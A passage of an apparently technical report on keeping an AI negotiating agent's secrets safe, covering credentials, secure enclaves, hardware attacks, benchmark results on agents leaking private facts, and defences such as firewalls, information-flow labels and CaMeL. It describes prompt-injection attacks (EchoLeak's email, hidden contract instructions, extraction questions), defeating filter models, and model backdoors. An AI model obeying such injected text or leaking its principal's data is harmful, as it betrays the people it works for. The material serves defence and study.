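Reliable identification can expose the principal's dealings, because others can track a lasting identifier. If the drug company's agent shows the same certificate to three manufacturers, they can compare records and learn that the company is talking to all of them. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI's certificates and logs may expose business relationships and patterns of communication. A central identity provider that validates every token can learn the same things from its own records.

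South and colleagues offer selective disclosure as a remedy. An agent can carry a verifiable credential, which is a signed set of claims in a format from the web standards body W3C, and show only the claims that an exchange requires. In one common construction, the issuer combines each claim cᵢ with a random string rᵢ, computes the hash hᵢ = H(rᵢ, cᵢ) and signs the list of hashes. To reveal one claim, the agent sends the signed list with that claim and its random string. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the list. The random strings prevent the recipient from guessing the other claims from their hashes.

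At first contact, the drug company's agent might prove that it represents a licensed medicines developer and has authority to negotiate. It could reveal the company's name once the manufacturer has signed a confidentiality agreement.

If two manufacturers receive the same signed list, they can match the copies and tell that they are dealing with the same company. To prevent this, the company would need a fresh credential for each manufacturer or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signature exists without revealing it. South and colleagues also note that verifiable credentials would have to reproduce OpenID Connect's well-tested tools for renewing and revoking tokens, and they expect most organisations to combine OpenID Connect with verifiable credentials. Someone must still be able to name the company if its agent breaks an agreement. This could be an intermediary that keeps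 the company's identity confidential until then. Even if the credential hides the company's name, the manufacturer may recognise the company from the trial summary if few companies have run a 400-patient trial of this kind of drug.

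## Running the agent where the operator cannot read its data

A narrow grant can keep the agent away from the patient records, but once the agent has opened the formula, the grant cannot protect it from the operator. The drug company can run the agent on its own machine, rent an ordinary cloud server under contract, or rent a secure enclave.

### Choosing the machine

If the company runs the agent on its own machine, it doesn't have to show its prompts to a cloud operator or a model provider. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that owners control their devices, researchers can inspect the hardware and software, and Apple has no privileged access to the devices. But a laptop or phone can run only fairly small, less capable models. Larger models need servers, and Cohere (2026), an AI company that sells hosted models, argues that owning them can be prohibitively expensive. A negotiating agent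 would also use the servers heavily for an hour and then wait two days for the manufacturer's reply.

Owning the hardware is not enough for a company that wants to run a closed model, because the provider keeps the weights secret. NVIDIA describes a way for the company to run such a model in its own environment, inside an enclave that hides the weights from the company. A key-release service lets the enclave read the weights only after checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware or software. The provider never sees the prompts or the replies.

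An ordinary cloud server is cheaper and simpler, but the company has to trust the operator's promise to keep its data private. Apple describes several ways a well-meaning operator can break that promise. A new software version may log more than the old one. A load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, may decrypt requests and record thousands of them while engineers look for a fault. Administrators have emergency access during outages, and criminals try to steal their credentials. End-to-end encryption alone can't solve this, because the model has to process the prompt unencrypted.

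| Where the agent runs | What it protects against | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own machine | Cloud operator, model provider | Malware, theft, the company's own staff | Small models, or expensive servers |
| Ordinary cloud under contract | Outsiders, and misuse that somebody discovers and can prove | Operator's staff and mistakes, anyone who breaks into its systems | Dependence on the operator's promises |
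| Secure enclave in a cloud | Operator's software and staff, other customers | Flaws in the chip or the program, physical attacks, side channels | Slower starts, some loss of speed, fewer models and regions |

### One request through an enclave

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that current server processors can put a whole virtual machine inside an enclave, creating a confidential virtual machine, or confidential machine for short. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. Suppose the company's agent asks a model in such a machine to compare the manufacturer's draft contract with the board's instructions. The details vary between services, but the following steps are typical.

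1. The enclave picks a secret number a and computes a public key, K = gᵃ, where g is a number that everyone knows. The arithmetic makes it infeasible to recover a from K.
2. The company sends a nonce, n. The hardware signs the software's hash h together with the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of R, the attestation report of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model: s = Sign(h, n, H(K), H(R)).
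3. The company checks the signature and compares all the values with what it expects. If they are wrong, it sends nothing.
4. The company picks its own secret number b and sends gᵇ. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who saw gᵃ and gᵇ cannot.
5. The company encrypts its prompt with the shared key. Networks and load balancers carry only the encrypted version.
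6. The enclave decrypts the prompt in its protected memory. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, the processor encrypts this memory with keys that it generates itself and that never leave it.
7. The prompt moves to the GPU over an authenticated, encrypted link. The GPU runs in a confidential mode that stops the host computer from reading its memory.
8. The model produces a reply, and the enclave encrypts it with the shared key and sends it back.
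9. The enclave deletes the prompt, the reply and the model's working data.

The hash of K in step 2 prevents a dishonest operator from intercepting the board's instructions. Without it, the operator could forward a valid statement from a real enclave but attach the operator's own public key. The company would complete every check and then encrypt the instructions with that key, which would let the operator read them.

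The working data in step 9 includes the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results about the text it has read so that it doesn't have to process that text again for each new word. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgenTEE* that someone who can read this cache may be able to reconstruct the confidential instructions in a prompt. The cache therefore needs to be deleted along with the prompt.

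Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements for the checking in step 3. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side examines the evidence directly. On Intel machines, a service called Intel Trust Authority examines it and issues a result that the customer's program accepts. The second arrangement is easier for the customer, but it means Intel both makes the chip and judges the evidence about it.

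Running a model on a confidential virtual machine slows a single request only slightly. Bodea and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The first word took 22.7 milliseconds to appear on an ordinary virtual machine and 31.8 milliseconds on a confidential one, and throughput differed by less than 3%.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is one of the most fully documented services. It handles Apple AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple set five requirements for it.

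| Requirement | Meaning | How Apple implements it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Deletion after the reply, and a new random disk key at every restart, so old data becomes unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits take the place of promises | Servers run only code that Apple has signed, and outside components such as load balancers hold no decryption keys |
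| No privileged access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even in an emergency | No remote login, no debugging mode and no general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one user without attacking the whole system | Requests that do not identify the user, spread over many servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | A public log of software hashes that nobody can alter unnoticed, and published copies of the software |

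The fourth requirement matters most to a company whose rival wants one particular formula. A relay run by a third party hides the user's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The load balancer then picks a few servers without receiving data that identifies the user, and the device encrypts the request for those servers only.

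Suppose each request goes to 5 possible servers out of 1,000, and an attacker controls one of the 1,000. The attacker can decrypt about 0.5% of requests and cannot choose which. This is good protection for someone who asks one sensitive question, but an agent may resend the same secret at every step of its task. Over 200 independent requests, the chance that at least one reaches the attacker's server is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker would not know who sent the request, but might recognise a drug formula by its content.

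Apple's devices send data only to servers whose software appears in the public log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry or once related updates are available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore rely on a new version before independent researchers can examine it.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe the platform as joint work by Apple and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent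 vendors, so breaking one vendor's chip is not enough to forge the evidence. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Gemini models. Enclaves on AMD processors receive the requests. The models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), on a platform with no remote login that Google described in November 2025 as comparable to a typical enclave. The user's device checks the first server, which checks the next, and so on, so the user relies on each server to check the next one properly. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, but at that time it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

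Google has since added a chip for business customers, the TPU 8tx, announced on 9 November 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). It protects data and model weights in hardware while processing them. Google says this protection causes almost no loss of speed (Williams, 2026, *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*). AMD processors host the chips, so the system still relies on another company's enclaves. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose these processors because Google's audited confidential software runs only on that type of processor.

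Until autumn 2026, Private AI Compute erased everything at the end of each task. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan to let it keep information between tasks. According to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), each user gets an encrypted store on Google's servers, and only the user's own devices hold the keys. When an assistant needs the stored information, the device connects to an enclave, which briefly decrypts the information, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts it all again. Google describes uses such as continuing a conversation on another device as possibilities, not available features.

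### Why memory is harder to protect

The licence talks last for weeks, so the company's agent also needs a memory. A service that handles single requests can discard its keys after each reply, which leaves little to steal. Stored memory needs a key that outlasts the machine. If the key exists only inside one chip, the memory is lost when the chip fails. If the operator keeps a copy, the operator can read the memory. Google's plan avoids both problems, but the assistant can't open its memory without the user's device. For an agent that negotiates overnight, the drug company would instead need to run its own key server, which would release the key only to an attested enclave.

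Every software update changes the program's hash, so someone must decide whether the new version may open the old memory. For a single request, the company can simply refuse a version it does not trust. With stored memory, the company may lose access to weeks of notes if it refuses the update, and accepting a bad one exposes all of them.

An operator can also do damage without decrypting anything. Suppose the board raises its minimum from £2.0 million to £2.2 million on Monday, and on Tuesday the operator replaces the agent's encrypted memory with Sunday's copy. The old copy is genuine, so it decrypts correctly, and the agent goes back to accepting £2.0 million. Omega, the agent platform that Bodea and colleagues built, numbers each memory entry with a counter that can only go up. If the counter stands at 58 and the newest entry in storage is number 57, the platform detects that an entry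 is missing. This works only if the operator cannot reset the counter.

A break-in is also worse for an agent than for a stateless server. An attacker who gets into an agent's unprotected memory may see the whole negotiation, whereas one who briefly controls a stateless server sees only the requests passing through it at that moment.

### Cohere's confidential Model Vault

Apple and Google built their private AI services for features on people's own devices, whereas Cohere's Model Vault is for businesses. Its encrypted version runs a model for one customer in a confidential machine with a confidential GPU. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, Cohere's staff, the cloud provider, the systems that manage the servers, and other customers should all be unable to read prompts and replies. The customer connects through a program on its own side. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault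 over the API*, this program checks the attestation, refuses to connect if the check fails, and encrypts the request.

The same documentation lists what the customer must still trust, including the processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's checking service and the customer's own computers. Cohere's programs are open source, but some of the hardware vendors' and cloud platform's low-level components are closed. Attestation can confirm that a closed component is genuine and which version it is, but the customer cannot examine how it works. An observer can still see when requests occur, how large they are and which model they go to. A competitor could learn something from a burst of long requests the night before a board meeting.

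Cohere offered the encrypted version only in the United States at first, with the European Union and Canada to follow, so a British drug company would have to send its data abroad to use it.

A larger limitation for agents is that the vault protects only the model. The harness, stored notes and tool connections stay wherever the customer runs them. If the drug company puts the harness on an ordinary cloud server, the server's operator can read the formula before it is encrypted. Forough and colleagues note that enclaves in general have this limitation, since protecting one component does not protect the memory, tools and message channels around it.

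### Many agents in one confidential machine

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is an obvious way to keep its data from the operator, but it can make agents slow to start. Bodea and colleagues found that such a machine takes about 18 seconds to start, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. AMD's chips also limit how many can run on one server. The researchers put the limit at about 500, though AMD gives a figure of more than 1,000 for its current generation. In a simulation with 10,000 agents on 64 servers, half of the requests waited less than 1.8 seconds for their agent to start work, but the slowest 1% waited more than 38 seconds. If the negotiator needs a specialist for one quick question, starting the specialist might take longer than answering the question.

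Omega puts many agents into one confidential machine and keeps them separate. It uses three of AMD's hardware privilege levels, so that less privileged software cannot read or change the memory of more privileged software.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the highest | A small monitor program | Checks the other software as the machine starts, and sets what each level may access |
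| 1 | The agent platform and its orchestrator | Starts agents, controls the GPU and storage, checks messages against the rules and keeps the log |
| 2, the lowest | Agents and the language model | Do the work, without direct access to the network or to one another's memory |

An agent must send a request to the orchestrator to call a tool or write to another agent. The company's policy might allow the negotiator to send messages only to the manufacturer, limit how often it may call a tool, or require a person's approval for certain actions. Because the orchestrator checks these rules outside the agent, a prompt injection cannot switch them off.

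Omega also saves time on attestation by reusing measurements. The full evidence covers the platform, the model, the agent, the request and the result. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while a request and its result took about 0.2 seconds. Omega measures the first three once, keeps those measurements in protected memory and then measures only what is new.

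| | Measuring everything each time | Measuring only what changes |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 25.7 seconds | 25.7 seconds |
| Each later request | 25.7 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 requests | About 43 minutes | About 46 seconds |

The final report links the result to the exact model, agent, policy and request that produced it. The drug company could use it to confirm that a proposed counter-offer came from the agent it had approved, under the rules it had set. Bodea and colleagues used an automated proof tool to verify that a valid report guarantees this link. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

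Starting an agent in Omega takes about a tenth of a second, roughly 180 times faster than starting a separate confidential machine. Agents also exchange messages three to seven times faster, because they share memory instead of using a network. In web tasks, each step took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines. Omega was still slower than non-confidential systems, with each step taking 7% longer on average than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of separation that many cloud services use. The researchers write in their introduction that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments", which overstates the result given the 36% gap with containers.

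The researchers also tested the policies against five kinds of prompt injection. Without policies, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts. With policies, none succeeded, although stopping attacks that changed the course of a task depended on a person refusing the action. The researchers wrote each policy to counter a known type of attack, so the result is stronger evidence that enforcement works than that a company would think of the right rules. The policies only partly restored the agents' usefulness. With a malicious instruction in its context, the best model made the correct tool call in 71% of cases without the policy and 81% with it, compared with 99% when there was no attack.

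The prototype did not yet include the three privilege levels or the checked start-up. The researchers estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so the speed figures are probably sound. However, the tests do not show how well the levels isolate a hostile agent from other agents on the same machine. This matters because a flaw in the orchestrator could expose every agent on a shared machine, whereas separate machines would contain the damage.

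### Separate machines on one device

AgenTEE, which Abdollahi and colleagues built for phones and other small devices, instead runs the agent, the language model and each outside application in separate confidential machines. Each can require attestation from the others before exchanging data. They communicate through shared memory that the device's operating system cannot read.

The setup lets several companies contribute secrets to a device that none of them controls. The model provider loads a public program into one confidential machine on the user's device. It checks the attestation over an encrypted connection and only then sends the secret weights. The agent's developer does the same with its code and instructions in another confidential machine on the device. Neither company can read what the other supplied, and the operating system can't read what either supplied.

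AgenTEE uses the Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to Arm processors. It keeps the hypervisor, about 300,000 lines of code, out of the trusted computing base and relies instead on a monitor program of about 27,000 lines. No commercial processor with this extension was available, so the researchers used a prototype on an inexpensive development board. Requests took less than 5.15% longer than when the agent and the model ran as ordinary programs.

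A chatbot using a model of 1 billion parameters was very slow, taking a median of 290 seconds to answer with protection and 278 seconds without it. The board has far less computing power than a modern phone, and the test didn't use a graphics chip. The researchers expect newer hardware to be much faster. They measured only two protected machines at a time, one for the agent and one for the model, so it is unknown how adding outside applications would affect performance.

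AgenTEE assumes that users trust their own devices and mainly protects the companies that supply the software. It would help the drug company indirectly. A provider that refuses to hand over its model might let it run in this protected form on the drug company's laptop, so the formula would never have to leave the building.

### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for which Apple paid a $150,000 reward. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj exploited a mistake in a server's startup check, which let him write files with the system's highest privileges and divert data about AI requests to his own machine. Attestation would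 not have warned anyone, because the flawed code was part of the software Apple had approved. Publishing its software and paying researchers to look for such mistakes did help Apple.

Language models are even harder to examine than ordinary programs. A hash can show that the model is the same one the company used last week, but not whether the provider trained it to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. If the weights are secret, the company can judge the model only by its answers. Omega lists attestation as its defence against a model with a hidden backdoor, but attestation only prevents someone from substituting a different model for the chosen one. Omega assumes that a component behaves properly once it has passed the check. Attestation also doesn't restrict what a genuine agent tells the manufacturer.

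A chain of agents creates another gap. Suppose the negotiator asks a search agent in another company's enclave to look for earlier patents, and the search agent sends part of the work to a translation agent. The negotiator can check evidence about the search agent before sending it anything, but that evidence does not identify the translation agent or show that the search agent checked it. To cover the whole chain, the negotiator would need recent evidence from every agent, linked to this task, and would have to know which software versions to accept from each company. The agents might also run on chips from different makers.

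Forough and colleagues list this kind of combined attestation as an unsolved problem. Omega avoids the problem for agents in the same machine because one orchestrator can measure them all. Google can have its servers check one another because it runs all of them. Until a common method exists, the drug company could forbid its agent to pass confidential material to any agent the company has not checked itself.

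### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require the attacker to open the server and place a small device between the memory and the rest of the computer. WireTap and Battering RAM work only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5. According to SecurityWeek, the device for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000 to build. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system.

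TEE.fail affects the current enclaves of both Intel and AMD. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used it to obtain secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Nvidia's confidential GPUs rely on these enclaves, so the attack undermines the GPUs' attestation too. The researchers said that an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The drug company could complete every check in step 3 and still send its formula to an unprotected computer.

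Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. This may be acceptable to many customers, because the attacker has to open the server, which a remote hacker or administrator cannot do. But the cloud operator owns the building and controls the operating system, so it has all the access the attack requires. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* points out that enclaves exist to reduce the trust customers must place in such remote servers. If the operator is willing to tamper with its own hardware, the company still depends on locks, inspections and the operator's reputation.

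Some attacks on enclaves require no physical access to the hardware. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several earlier attacks that used only software, including CacheWarp in 2023, which defeated AMD's protection against changes to an enclave's memory, and Heckler in 2024, which affected Intel's TDX. A private AI service can also leak information through the systems around the enclave. When the security firm NCC Group examined Google's Private AI Compute in 2025, it found that timing differences at the relay that hides users' network addresses could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the signal hard to pick out.

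Apple's design assumes that some attacks on hardware will succeed. Apple photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them, and checks them again on arrival with an outside observer present. It also spreads requests across servers so that one compromised server is of limited use to an attacker. A smaller provider may not be able to afford such measures, and a customer with a dedicated machine can't hide its requests among those of other users.

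The drug company could reasonably protect its formula more carefully than its minimum price. Few attackers would tamper with a server to learn a price that is only useful for a short time, so an enclave from a reputable operator is probably enough to protect it. The agent can conduct most of the negotiation from the trial summary, so the company can keep the formula on its own premises until the manufacturer has a reason to see it.

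## Stopping the agent from revealing what it knows

An enclave doesn't stop the agent itself from sending the formula to the manufacturer. The agent might do this because it misjudges what the manufacturer needs to know, or because someone tricks it with a routine-sounding question or with instructions hidden in a contract.

### When a disclosure is wrong

The drug company can't simply divide its information into secret and public, because almost everything the agent holds is appropriate to share with someone. The chemists need the formula, regulators need the trial results and the manufacturer needs the delivery date. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people originally shared the information. Whether it does depends on the sender, the recipient, the person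 concerned and the kind of information. The 400 trial participants gave their medical histories to doctors for research, so the company's statisticians may read them, but a manufacturer bidding for a licence may not.

Often the agent should reveal only part of what it knows, rather than everything or nothing. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) gives the example of an employee with a medical appointment. A colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know that she is busy from 10 to 11, but not why. Similarly, the manufacturer may need to know that the medicine must stay cold, but not which compound makes this necessary.

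Nobody writes all these norms down, and people don't fully agree about them. Gupta and colleagues asked human annotators which facts were appropriate for a task and who should have access to a fact. The answers matched the researchers' labels in 86.5% of cases on the first question and 80.6% on the second. An agent's score on such a test therefore depends partly on whose norms the testers chose.

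### How often agents leak

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that could read a user's emails, financial records, medical history and calendar. Each assistant planned a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package by talking to a service provider's agent. The provider's agent made 611 attempts to extract private facts, each with a plausible reason. For example, it asked about a user's retirement plans, supposedly to find them a suitable home. A language model then compared the assistant's messages with a prepared list of the private facts.

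On the travel tasks, these attempts succeeded in 89% of cases against GPT-5, 56% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 28% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that more capable models leak more, because an assistant that tailors its plans well also shares more detail. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of its plans as GPT-5 did (95% against 97%), so a model can plan well without leaking as often as GPT-5.

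Agents also leak when nobody is trying to make them. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each holding private facts that affected its preferences. GPT-5 revealed 35.1% of these facts when its instructions didn't identify which were private, and 25.0% when they listed the private facts and the penalties for disclosure. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed 56.0% and 50.7%. Most leaks were hints. With explicit instructions, GPT-5 revealed 5.0% of the facts in full and hinted at another 20.0%. In the licence negotiation, a hint such as "we have a little room below £2.2 million" would help the other side almost as much as the exact figure. The agents also negotiated poorly. Without the privacy instructions, GPT-5's groups reached agreement in only 5.3% of cases.

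Those models are now at least a year old. *PiSAs* tested newer ones in 265 scenarios in which colleagues share a system of agents, with no attacker and no conflicting goals. The agents could solve every task without using inappropriate information, and their instructions told them to put privacy first. Either a single agent held everyone's information, or each person had a separate agent and the agents had to ask one another for facts.

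| Model | One agent: inappropriate facts passed on | One agent: needed facts found | Separate agents: inappropriate facts passed on | Separate agents: needed facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 11.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 19.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 98.0% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 11.4% | 67.5% |

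These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any run. They also looked for leaks in the facts an agent gathered before its decision and in messages between agents, not in the final answer. Even so, the table shows that separating the agents reduced leaks largely because they shared less information overall, including information the task required.

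Whether an agent revealed a fact depended more on the kind of fact than on the choice of model. With a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision. The drug company's agent is therefore unlikely to mention a patient's name by accident, but much more likely to explain that the company needs a quick deal because its funding runs out in March.

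Long-term memory added another way for restricted facts to leak. When Gupta and colleagues gave separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents private and shared memory, the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak attack of 2025 involved no conversation. An email made Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) uses the attack as its practical example of prompt injection through retrieved material. Copilot helps office workers by searching their emails and documents, so the attacker only had to get a message into the victim's inbox. A 2024 attack on Copilot sent out the stolen data only when the user clicked a link.

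The drug company's agent has the same weakness if it searches the company's inbox. The manufacturer, or anyone else who knows the address, could send an email in June that the agent retrieves in July while the board's pricing memo is also in its context.

### Instructions, training and filters

The easiest defence is to tell the agent what to keep private. In *MAGPIE* this reduced the leak rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, which is useful but far from enough. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in documents, or to follow privacy norms. In *PiSAs*, one model with privacy training did much worse than general models without it, passing on 76% of the facts that were inappropriate to share. It had only 4 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence of what the same training would do for a large model.

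A deeper problem is that training only makes disclosure less likely. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A counterparty can make that many attempts over several weeks of talks.

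A company can use a filter model to check or rewrite what the agent produces and catch leaks that the agent lets through. In *PiSAs*, two such filters reduced the share of inappropriate facts that GPT-5.6 Sol passed on from 24.8% to about 6%. But the share of needed facts that got through also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9% with one filter and 74.6% with the other. The company can run a filter on its own side, in an enclave that both companies share, or at a third party that checks messages.

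A filter is still a language model, and attackers can prepare text that defeats both the filter and the agent. If the filter reads the whole conversation, the manufacturer's messages can influence it too.

### Giving the agent less to reveal

Data minimisation means giving the agent only what its task requires. The simplest version supplies each item in full if the task needs it and withholds it entirely otherwise. This works for the patient records, but not for an email in which a chemist mentions both the delivery date and a problem with the formula.

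*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to make data less detailed before it reaches the agent. Following fixed rules for each type of task, the model replaces a home address with "the Paris area", for example, or a list of medicines with a dietary requirement. It receives the rules and the raw data but none of the other side's messages, so the other side can't persuade it to release more detail.

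A second component converts each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as price, date and number of rooms, and ordinary software then checks every value. The form has no field for a request such as "our compliance department urgently requires your client's prescriptions", so the request is dropped. Names of hotels and airlines could carry hidden text, so the software replaces them with labels such as "hotel_3".

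The researchers ran these defences, which they call firewalls, on the *ConVerse* travel tasks with GPT-5.

| Protection | Attempts to extract private facts that succeeded | Attempts to manipulate the assistant that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less detailed data | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming messages as forms | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The assistants completed about as much of their plans as before. Removing the other side's persuasive language protected private facts even better than removing detail from the data, which suggests that much of the leakage came from the assistants responding to requests.

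Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their two firewalls with an all-or-nothing filter, which let 67.3% of the extraction attempts succeed, against 5.5% for the firewalls. The comparison gave the firewalls an advantage, because it used the same two user profiles from which they had learned their rules and because the filter had no protection against persuasive messages. But the rules transferred well to profiles that the system had not seen. With GPT-5, 9.1% of attempts succeeded on those profiles, compared with 6.4% on the others.

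Most of the remaining leaks gave appropriate kinds of facts in too much detail, such as an exact sum where a range would do. Several vague facts can also identify someone or something when combined. The manufacturer might work out the compound from the disease, storage temperature and dose, even if none of these reveals it alone.

The licence negotiation suits this approach fairly well, because an offer consists mainly of a price, a volume, a date and a territory. The company could even keep the £2.0 million minimum from the agent by having the board approve an offer for each round and giving the agent only the current one. Discussions about how to make the medicine would be harder to fit into a form.

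### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control takes the decision away from the model, because software outside the model attaches the labels and carries them along. If someone makes a new item y from sources x₁ to xₙ, and R(x) is the set of parties that may receive x, then

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

The platform may send the new item y to a recipient p only if p is in R(y), so every restriction on its sources also applies to y.

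Suppose the agent writes an email using the formula and the delivery date.

| Item | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Formula | Head of licensing, company chemists |
| Delivery date | Head of licensing, company chemists, manufacturer |
| Email written from both | Head of licensing, company chemists |

The platform delivers the email if it is addressed to a chemist and blocks it if it is addressed to the manufacturer, regardless of how the manufacturer asked or whether the agent thought the disclosure was harmless.

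The platform would also block the email if it said only "Please deliver by 1 September". Anything in a language model's context can affect what it writes, so the software can't determine whether the wording reveals something about the formula. To send the date, the company needs a separate model call that is given the date but not the formula, or a standard email with a blank for the date.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. A rule could then allow untrusted data in the text of an email but not let it determine the recipient. This would stop an instruction in the manufacturer's contract from controlling where the agent sends the pricing memo.

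### How CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from reading

If an agent reads an untrusted document early in its task, everything it does afterwards becomes untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this by keeping such documents away from the model that decides what to do.

Suppose the head of licensing asks her agent to find the delivery date in the manufacturer's draft contract and email it to the production manager. CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, would handle this task as follows.

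1. A planning model reads her request, but not the contract. It writes a short program that fetches the contract, extracts the date, looks up the production manager's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the contract and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model reads the contract and returns the date. This model is quarantined, meaning that it has no tools and can only answer questions.
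4. The interpreter stores the answer with the contract's labels. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the recipient, the contents and their labels, and allows or refuses the action.

If the contract contains hidden instructions to attach the pricing memo, only the quarantined model reads them, and it has neither the memo nor any way to send it. The instructions could still make the model return the wrong date. CaMeL protects the choice of actions but relies on the policy in step 5 to catch harmful values in an otherwise correct plan.

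*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns an untrusted document, FIDES can store it under a name such as "document 1" and show the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the document to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If the planning model has to read the document, its context takes on the document's labels, and stricter rules apply to whatever it does next.

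Agents complete fewer tasks under both designs. The FIDES paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's loss there as comparatively modest. The size of the loss depends on how much of a task the agent can plan in advance. CaMeL can extract a date from a contract, but it can't easily follow an instruction such as "do whatever the contract's annex requires", because it must write the program before anyone has read the annex.

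Abdelnabi and colleagues think this rules such designs out for open conversations between agents, where each step depends on what the other side just said. That is probably too strong for a price negotiation. A program can contain a branch for each kind of reply. For example, it could accept any offer of £2.5 million or more and otherwise make the next approved offer. The manufacturer's reply determines which branch runs but can't add a new one.

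*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied this kind of planning to a much harder problem, operating programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice through their screens. The AgentDojo plans needed only about five tool calls each. What appears next on a screen is hard to predict, so the planning model has to prepare many branches. The quality of the planning model largely determined how many tasks the system completed. The branches also allow a new kind of attack, in which someone steers the agent into the wrong branch.

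### When protected agents work together

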